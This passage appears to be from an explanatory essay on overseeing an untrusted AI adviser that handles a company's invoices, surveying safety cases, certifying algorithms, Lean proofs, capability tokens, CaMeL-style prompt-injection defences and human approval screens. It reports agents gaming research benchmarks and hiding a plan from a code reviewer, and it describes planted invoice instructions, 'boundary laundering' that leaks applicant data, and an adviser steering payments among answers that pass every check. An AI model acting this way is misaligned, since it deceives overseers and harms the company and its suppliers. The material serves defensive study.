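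Evaluators could include the manager in the evaluation by planting false invoices and counting how many the manager approves, but people are much harder to test than software. If the manager refused all of 60 false invoices, the true approval rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 refusals in a row. Software can be tested 3,000 times overnight, but a manager would become suspicious after the first few false invoices and behave differently. A short evaluation would also miss influence that built up over months. For disputed bills, the evaluators themselves may not know the right answer.

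In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) show how easily a careful analysis can leave out influence over people. They drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write its product code. They aim to show that the chance of unacceptable harm (a death or a loss of more than $10 million) over three months is below 1 in 10,000. They allot a quarter of that, 1 in 40,000, to harm from an agent that covertly pursues its own goals.

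To limit harm from such an agent's code, the draft relies mainly on checks that should catch bad code and on physical controls that should keep a robot safe if bad code gets through. It also includes an argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, but Barrett and colleagues expect to drop that argument because of weaknesses in its evidence. The draft is unfinished and supports only a decision to keep developing the controls.

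Barrett and colleagues then compared the draft with guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on human insiders. They were surprised that the draft did not consider whether the AI might be a malign influence on employees, or might increase the skills of an employee who already meant harm. The draft also left out the possibility of an AI helping an outsider gain access to the company's systems, because a separate case was supposed to cover misuse.

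The guidance treats capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for harmful behaviour, but the draft contains little about motivation. Barrett and colleagues explain that it instead assumes the AI is misaligned and relies on controls to detect or withstand what the AI does. This is a reasonable way to protect a robot, because its speed can be physically limited whatever its code contains. A company can cap a manager's spending, but it has no equivalent way to limit the manager's beliefs.

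The draft does cover one kind of influence, in which an AI manipulates the safety assessment itself, for instance by making the case too complex for the decision maker to follow or by creating pressure to accept it. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the person who signs the case can explain it, challenge it and predict what the system will do. They also list an unresolved objection, that long use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this objection as serious and do not expect more evidence or better arguments to settle it.

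### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

AI developers have to combine these kinds of evidence when they judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026).

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It then argues that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. It bases this second claim partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which suggests that such misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also cites its alignment tests and experiments in which it deliberately designed training to be adversarial.

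Anthropic separately assesses misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Sobel's enemy, who is honest until the stakes are high, would be an example. Anthropic judges the expected harm from unknown misalignment of this kind to be low, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less confident in its safeguards against hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and calls their success only "somewhat likely". It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

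The safeguards that can block a model outright, such as isolated computing environments, reviews of code changes and automated filters, mainly limit the actions it can take. Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the models, which could catch bad advice if the monitoring identified it as bad. In an earlier report on sabotage risk, Anthropic did recognise the danger from advice, warning that models used heavily by powerful organisations might manipulate decision-making.

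METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

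The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

If the risk seems low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited, that conclusion may not hold for the next model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for this review. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

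A company that uses an AI model can't use a developer's "low" rating to estimate how likely its own assistant is to be honest. The rating concerns catastrophes, and misleading one manager about one bill takes far less ability than causing a catastrophe. The developer's safeguards may not protect the company either. Barrett and colleagues noticed both problems when they tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its own use of its models. They interpreted its threshold for severe harm as more than a billion dollars, far more than many customers would accept, and customers don't get Google's internal oversight. They knew of no published case that a model is aligned well enough to be safe wherever a customer uses it, so for now customers have to design and justify their own controls.

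## Advice that can be checked without trusting its source

If the company can check each answer, it doesn't need to know whether its assistant is honest, so it needs no track record or estimate of how likely the assistant is to be aligned. For some questions, the assistant can supply evidence along with its answer, and a simple program that the company trusts can check whether the evidence proves the answer. If the evidence proves it, the answer is right even if the assistant is hostile.

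### Certifying algorithms

Suppose an adviser reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A sceptic could check this by dividing 8,051 by one number after another. If the adviser adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the sceptic can check the claim with a single multiplication, without knowing how the adviser found the factors.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs whose answers can be checked without trusting the program. With every answer, a certifying algorithm produces a witness, which is an easily checked proof that this particular answer is correct. A separate program, the checker, takes the question, the answer and the witness, and accepts or rejects the answer.

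The first example is deciding whether each point of a network can be given one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A company faces this problem if it wants to divide its staff into two audit teams and certain pairs of people may not serve together. If such a division exists, it is the witness, and the checker confirms that no forbidden pair is on the same team.

If no division exists, the witness is an odd cycle, which is a ring of an odd number of people where no two neighbours may serve together. In a ring of five, the teams would have to alternate, so the first, third and fifth people would be on the same team. But the fifth person is next to the first, so the division is impossible. The checker counts the people in the ring and looks up each neighbouring pair in the company's own list of forbidden pairs.

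To find a witness, the program puts one person on the red team, everyone who may not serve with that person on the blue team, and continues alternating in this way. If a forbidden pair ends up on the same team, the program traces each of the two back through the people who determined their team until the trails meet. The trails and the forbidden pair form an odd ring.

The manager needs to see why an odd ring rules out a division, but doesn't have to know this procedure or that every impossible case contains an odd ring. McConnell and colleagues insist on that understanding, because even a simple checker is of little use to people who can't see why the witness proves the answer. In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn adds that the main program can stay secret. The approach therefore suits AI models, whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

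The approach arose as a defence against bugs, and Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted it after finding one in their own software. It also works against malice, provided that the adviser can't alter the checker or exploit a bug in it. But a hostile adviser can still withhold an answer. An adviser who says "I found no factor" has proved nothing and may be hiding one. The team problem is safer because both possible answers have a witness, so a program that fails to provide one is either incompetent or withholding it. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many other problems nobody had yet found a suitable witness.

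### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the same idea to programs from untrusted sources. Suppose the assistant writes a small program to run inside the company's payment service. The company first sets a safety policy, for example that the program may never write to the memory that holds the list of approved accounts. The assistant delivers the program with a formal proof that the program obeys this policy. The company's own software works out from the program's instructions what must be true for the program to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

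This prevents an attacker from attaching a valid proof about a different, harmless program. If someone alters the program after delivery, the statement to be proved usually changes too, and the old proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. After the check, the company can run the program without monitoring each step for violations. But the proof covers only the policy, so a program that never changes the list of accounts could still pay the wrong supplier on that list.

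### An AI-generated proof certified in Lean

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a quantum computing problem open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about long random strings of zeros and ones. If a quantum computer answers such a question with *T* reads of the string, an ordinary computer can closely estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" for all but a small fraction of strings. The number of reads the ordinary computer needs grows at most like a fixed power of *T*, so the quantum computer's advantage in reads can't be exponential.

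PSI's system wrote the proof in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the kernel checked the main theorem and the paper's formulation of the original conjecture.

Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, accepted the proof before he understood it. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) gives two reasons: the proof had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Neither reason depends on the model's honesty. In 2019, Aaronson had written about an earlier attempt at a proof, which turned out to be wrong.

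Human readers may not always be available as a second safeguard. Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At one line a second, a person working full time would need more than two years just to read it.

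### What people must still judge

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it means something else. An author can also redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The maintainers of Lean's mathematics library have checked the statements of several famous problems it contains. For other theorems, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because the expert reads only the statement and the definitions it depends on.

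The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking both with a tool called Comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted environment and leaves the proof blank, and the AI supplies a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Axioms are restricted because a false one could make anything provable.

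Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while the computer processes it, so a malicious file could take over the machine and make any later check meaningless. Comparator therefore processes the file in an isolated environment and checks the exported proof outside it. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the isolation, at least one of the checking programs and the wording of the statement. Somebody must check the wording for each proof, but the rest stays the same, so experts can examine it carefully once.

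People must also judge what a theorem implies. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and his co-author had already conjectured did not exist. He added that it does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors numbers. An AI adviser could likewise prove a theorem and then misdescribe what it implies.

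### Checking payment advice

Checking an answer without trusting its source requires a precise question, a checker that the adviser can't tamper with, and a check that takes less work than finding the answer. Some advice about invoices meets all these conditions. For example, if the assistant reports that an invoice is a duplicate and identifies the earlier one, the user can compare the two.

A proof can show that the company's records list a delivery, but not that the goods arrived. The company therefore also has to trust the records, and the check is worthless if the assistant can edit them. A claim that a consultant did poor work is even harder to check, because "poor" has no precise definition and a manager may have to read all of a long correspondence to check the assistant's summary of it.

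### Choosing among correct answers

When a question has many correct answers, an adviser can also serve its own ends by choosing among them. Suppose the company has approved twenty invoices of 10,000 euros each but can spend only 100,000 euros this week, so it asks the assistant which ten to pay now. A checker confirms that all ten invoices are approved, that the total is within budget and that the other ten can wait a week without missing a deadline.

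If any of the twenty invoices can wait, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten to pay now, and the checker accepts them all. Suppose four of the invoices come from a supplier that the assistant favours. The assistant can choose among the 8,008 selections that include all four, and leave a rival supplier waiting. If it does this every week, the rival may run short of cash or stop offering the company good terms, even though every selection passes the check.

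The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes the same problem in mathematics. If a user asks for a number greater than 37, the tool accepts 38, whether or not that is a useful answer. If a user asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, it accepts "the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The documentation therefore requires an additional check by a person or another program whenever the solver fills in part of the question.

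A stricter question leaves the assistant less choice. The company could ask which suppliers to pay early to earn the largest total discount, and require a proof that no other selection earns more. Certifying algorithms can supply such proofs for some optimisation problems. The assistant could then choose only among selections that tie for the largest discount. But it might now favour suppliers that offer discounts over small firms that need the money sooner, because the company's question didn't mention that need.

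The company could also look for patterns. If somebody chose ten of the twenty invoices at random, all four of the favoured supplier's invoices would be among them about 4 percent of the time, and this would happen three weeks in a row less than once in 10,000 times. Such a pattern would give the manager a reason to ask about it, though it wouldn't prove favouritism, since that supplier may offer the best terms. Alternatively, a simple program could choose the invoices at random, which would remove the assistant's influence along with any benefit from its judgement.

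### From proofs to strategy

Most advice comes without a proof, but some of it is much easier to check than the rest.

| Kind of advice | What a company can check before acting | What it must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | That the statement is the intended one |
| Code with tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Forecast that resolves | The facts behind it | The probability, until the event happens or doesn't |
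| Strategy | Some of the facts behind it | How to weigh them, often permanently |

Tests can show that code works on particular inputs, but a hostile programmer needs only one input that nobody tests. A payment program could handle 10,000 test invoices correctly and still contain an instruction to redirect the money when an invoice is for exactly 48,217.36 euros. Random tests would almost certainly miss it. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but only for properties that somebody has stated precisely.

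A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the squared error. If an assistant tells a company that a supplier has a 0.9 probability of delivering on time, the penalty is 0.01 if the supplier does and 0.81 if it doesn't. An adviser that wants to minimise its expected penalty should report the probability it believes. But a hostile adviser may accept a large penalty on one important forecast, and the company learns of the mistake only after acting on it. Some forecasts can also never be scored, such as a prediction of late deliveries from a supplier that the company then drops.

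### Research that can be measured and research that cannot

Two studies from August 2026 show how much this difference matters in AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and improved them based on scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure.

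A separate program did the scoring. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to one further benchmark for each failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on that hidden benchmark. The researchers then tested the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and refine their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure.

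Chen and colleagues caught agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or hid a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might have been more successful.

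The checks also missed some side effects. Each method had to pass a test for significant damage to the model's general abilities. The model's ability to follow instructions still fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The methods passed because the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

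Much safety research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work, because many research tasks are hard for people to supervise.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one such task, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No experiment had settled the question, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answers. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test included only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

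The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably, and even the best may have done little better than guessing. The comparison also somewhat favours the researchers because they, unlike the models, could discuss the proposals.

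These results show that models disagree with experienced researchers, but not necessarily that the models are wrong. The human figures matter more for a manager who wants to check strategic advice. Even in these unusually clear cases, researchers would agree with the chosen answer only about three times in four. If a model and an expert disagree about a proposal, neither has evidence that would settle the matter, so a hostile model could recommend a poor research direction and defend it as an ordinary difference of opinion.

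A company can make strategic advice easier to check by asking for it in parts. Suppose the assistant recommends dropping a supplier. It can list the late deliveries, which the manager can compare with the warehouse records, and estimate the savings from switching, which the manager can partly check against the accounts within a year. The manager still has to judge whether those savings justify losing a supplier of ten years' standing, and can discount the assistant's opinion on that or ask another model. The list of late deliveries can also mislead even if every entry is correct, because the assistant may have left out forty deliveries that arrived on time.

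## Capability security and where its protection ends

When a company can't check the assistant's advice, it can still limit what the assistant does with its own permissions. Capability security allows very precise limits, because each capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one resource and grants access to it. The assistant needs that token to use the resource, even if it already knows the resource's name.

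Ordinary computer accounts separate a resource's name from the permission to use it. A program names a file or a bank account, and the system allows or refuses the request based on whose login the program is running under. A program running under the manager's login can therefore do everything the manager can, including things its task doesn't require. Security engineers call this ambient authority, and it let Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file.

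A capability system has no ambient authority. A program can use only the references somebody has given it, and it can't obtain one by guessing a name. This makes it practical to follow the principle of least authority, under which each component gets only the power its current task requires.

### From a company login to a single payment

Suppose the assistant has to pay a printing firm's invoice for 4,200 euros from an account that holds 300,000. The company could give it the general bank login or a token with narrower permissions. Each row of the table adds a restriction to the row above.

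| What the assistant holds | Attacks this step removes | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Company login | None | Emptying the account, changing suppliers' details, copying statements |
| Token for payments only | Changing suppliers' details, copying statements | Paying any amount to anyone |
| Token for one payee | Sending money to a stranger | Overpaying the printing firm |
| Token for one payee and one amount | Overpaying in a single payment | Paying twice, or paying after the company has cancelled the order |
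| Token for one payee, one amount, one hour and one use | Paying twice, or paying days later | Paying a false invoice that the manager approved |

The time limit alone would not prevent repeat payments, because the assistant could pay 4,200 euros five times within the hour. The bank therefore has to cancel the token after its first use. The payee's account number also has to come from the company's supplier register. If the assistant copies it from the invoice, a valid token can name a fraudster's account.

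With the last token, the assistant can't misdirect any money and can spend at most 4,200 euros, whatever has gone wrong inside it. It can still do some harm by not paying, since a token permits a payment but doesn't force one. Somebody also has to decide what each token permits. In this company the manager's approval releases the token, so a manager who approves a bad payment releases a token for it.

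### What agent frameworks check by default

Common software for building AI agents leaves most of these restrictions to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, published in June 2026 by the independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic, audits the public source code of specific versions of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The audit examines whether, after a model requests an action, the software compares the actual values, such as the payee and the amount, with a policy and refuses the action if the check fails.

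All three products restrict which tools a model may use, but none of them checks the values the model passes to those tools by default. Mellafe Zuvic calls the restriction on tools "capability gating". It is much weaker than a capability in the sense used here, because a model with access to a payment tool can still choose the payee and the amount. Capability gating corresponds to the second row of the table.

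To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system in LangChain. He replaced the compromised model with a fixed request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same request because the attacker's account was not on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also caps amounts, guards against repeated payments and refuses anything its policy doesn't mention. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks, as well as 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that was told why each one was refused.

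An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed a simple comparison with the ceiling. The results come from one author testing his own control against mocked payments. The finding concerns what a developer gets without extra work. Developers can add their own checks to all three products, and Stripe's servers may apply others that the audit couldn't examine.

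ScopeGate requires that no part of its policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and this condition is hard to meet in an office. If the manager adds a supplier to the verified list because the assistant recommended it, the list no longer meets the condition, even though all the software worked correctly.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A token for one payee and one amount works when the company knows both in advance. Often the assistant has to read the invoice to learn the amount, and the invoice may contain planted instructions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in CaMeL (2025). Willison welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two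 and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. It never reads the invoice. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts particular facts from the invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

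Suppose the user asks CaMeL to pay the printing firm's March invoice. The planning model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount, looks up the firm's account in the supplier register and makes the payment. If the invoice contains hidden instructions to make a second payment to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads them, and that model can't add a step to the program. But the hidden instructions might make it report 42,000 euros instead of 4,200. The labels show that the amount came from the invoice, so a policy can block the payment until the amount has been confirmed against the purchase order.

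CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but makes agents much less useful. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, reran it with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Of 13,935 attacks, 2,322 succeeded without a defence and 20 succeeded with CaMeL. But when there were no attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 59.4 to 24.9 percent and used more than three times as much text per task. Many small models couldn't reliably write a program that ran, and one failed in 68 percent of its attempts.

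Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a benchmark of professional tasks in which several agents work together. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Capability security may reduce an agent's usefulness more on open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must adapt to what they find, reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks performed poorly. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for protecting agents' memory, reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. A program written before anyone has opened the documents is much better suited to "pay the March invoice" than to "sort out whatever this supplier needs".

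### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each action as it happens. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also examines the whole program before any step runs. For example, a company could require the program to get a warehouse confirmation before making any payment. If a route to a payment skips that step, the planning model receives the route as a counterexample and tries to repair the program.

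CapLite's planning model produces a fixed list of actions before the agent reads anything, so the system doesn't rely on a model to write the program. Ordinary code then permits a payment only if the user's own request states the payee and the amount, or the user confirms them. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. When it wasn't under attack, CapLite completed 28.1 percent of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as much text. But it has to ask the user to confirm the payment whenever the amount appears only on the invoice.

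These guarantees cover an agent's actions but not its advice. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker plants an instruction only to include a certain sentence in the agent's answer to the user. Xu and colleagues state that such attacks are outside CapLite's guarantee, and in the run they show, CapLite repeated the sentence. CaMeL's planning model never read the text that contained the sentence, but a user who asked CaMeL to summarise that text would receive whatever the quarantined model wrote.

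Advice can also cause harm when it passes from one protected agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent queried the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. A planted entry in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their programs, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, along with the planted instruction. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

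Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

The manager is in much the same position as the third agent, since the manager uses the assistant's text to decide what to do. But the same remedy doesn't work here, because a manager can't judge a disputed bill without reading about it.

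### Approval as endorsement

Computer security has a name for what happens when the manager accepts such text. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba proposed a formal model for protecting reliable data from unreliable data, as a counterpart to the Bell–LaPadula model for secrets. Each piece of data has an integrity label, and a high-integrity process may not read low-integrity data. Many later systems allow the reading but lower the label of the result. If *I*(*x*) is the integrity of *x*, a value computed from several inputs gets the lowest integrity among them:

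*I*(result) = min(*I*(*x*₁), …, *I*(*xₙ*)).

Rewriting data doesn't raise its integrity label. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, a summary of a low-integrity email also has low integrity. By the same rule, if the assistant compares an outsider's invoice with a reliable purchase order and delivery record, its recommendation has low integrity, like the invoice.

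Applied strictly, the rule would stop the company from ever paying an invoice, because every invoice comes from outside. Practical systems therefore include endorsement, a step that declares a piece of low-integrity data fit for a high-integrity decision. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing AI agents, defines endorsement as a step that changes a value's label but not the value itself. The payment service will therefore accept a false amount once the system has endorsed it.

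A manager who clicks "approve" is making an endorsement. Suppose the screen shows "Invoice 2217 matches order 880, and the goods arrived on 3 March. Recommend payment." The assistant wrote those sentences after reading the invoice, so they have low integrity. After the click, the payment service treats the payment as fully authorised. The manager may have meant to endorse only the payment, but has also endorsed the assistant's account of the delivery, perhaps without noticing.

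*The LLMbda Calculus* has a safeguard that approval screens usually lack. If untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement step, the value being endorsed stays untrusted. With an office approval screen, the assistant may decide which invoices to present as routine and when to present them, and the manager's click still counts as approval.

Jiang and colleagues prove what endorsement can guarantee when software enforces it strictly. In PerMIT, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The Lean proof assistant has verified the core of the argument. Every attack they consider must therefore pass through a confirmation, so an auditor knows where to look. But Jiang and colleagues also state that "trusted" in their system refers to a value's origin and authorisation, not to whether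 the value is correct.

PerMIT's confirmations also permit more than the single-payment token does. A confirmed value can be reused with the same tool, both later and for other purposes. If the manager confirmed an account number for a 50-euro refund, a large payment could later go to that account, provided the manager had also typed or confirmed the larger amount at some point.

### How often people approve

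Endorsement protects the company only if people sometimes refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the same report is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more permission requests.

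The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic published the result to support a product change that has an automatic classifier review commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It would help little with advice, because if the assistant only recommends a payment and the manager enters it by hand, the classifier has no command to block.

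If the manager did no better than the testers, about 17 of every 20 false invoices would get through. Payments staff may well be more careful than the testers were. The decline over a session is more worrying for a company with 400 invoices a month, and the manager should probably be asked to review fewer requests. Users of Claude Code do examine some requests more closely. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, though many of those plans may have been poor rather than dangerous.

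### Powers that the assistant borrows

Capabilities put a firm limit on the harm the assistant can do directly. If it has a token for 4,200 euros, no planted instruction, fault or hidden goal lets it spend 4,201 by itself. But capabilities don't limit the authority the assistant has through the manager, who could settle the consultancy bill on its bad advice without anyone misusing a capability.

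The manager may also be able to issue capabilities. If the assistant reports that the monthly cap is delaying urgent payments, and the manager raises the cap, the assistant has gained a permission by asking for it. A strict token system then protects only until the manager grants the next such request.

Giving the manager fewer powers would help, but someone in the company must be able to settle disputes, add suppliers and change limits, and that person will need advice.

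### Approvals based on independent records

Defenders of capability security can reasonably reply that the manager doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary, because software can build the approval screen from records that the assistant can't alter. The account number would come from the supplier register, the price from the purchasing system and the delivery date from the warehouse. The assistant could still do the tedious work of finding the order that belongs to each invoice, and ordinary code would check that the two match.

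Banks already apply part of this idea. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that European rules for remote payments require the customer's authentication code to be tied to the payee and amount on the screen, so that the code stops working if either changes. They propose the same for AI agents, with an approval card that trusted software builds from the action awaiting approval.

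In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly copies an outside address. Fifteen language models acted as the approver. All of them approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which left out the copy, and all refused it when the card listed both recipients. Across all attacks in this part of the study, the card raised the share the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. It also led them to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

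Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar card into a web browser that an AI agent operates. With the card, attacks that had succeeded at least 68 percent of the time never succeeded. Both studies show that an accurate card makes an attack visible, but neither used human approvers, so they don't show how often a busy person would notice it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem from the request alone and has to know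 where the file's contents came from.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests of this general kind, half of them unsafe. The evidence came from a trusted monitor, so it didn't depend on the agent's account.

| What the reviewer was shown | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
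| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference between the last two rows could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Checking 400 invoices a month would take less than four hours at 33 seconds each, compared with 67 hours at ten minutes each.

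With the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although it showed them the evidence. The screen can show only what the monitor detects, and in a separate test the monitor detected 89 percent of the violations. For ordinary invoices, a company can avoid much of this weakness by having code refuse any payment whose records don't match and asking the manager only about the exceptions.

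The exceptions are the cases where the manager most needs advice. In the consultancy dispute, no record shows whether the work was good enough. If the manager relies on the assistant to judge that, a token that permits only a payment of the agreed sum to the right consultants doesn't make the judgement any more reliable.

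## Insider-threat practice applied to an adviser

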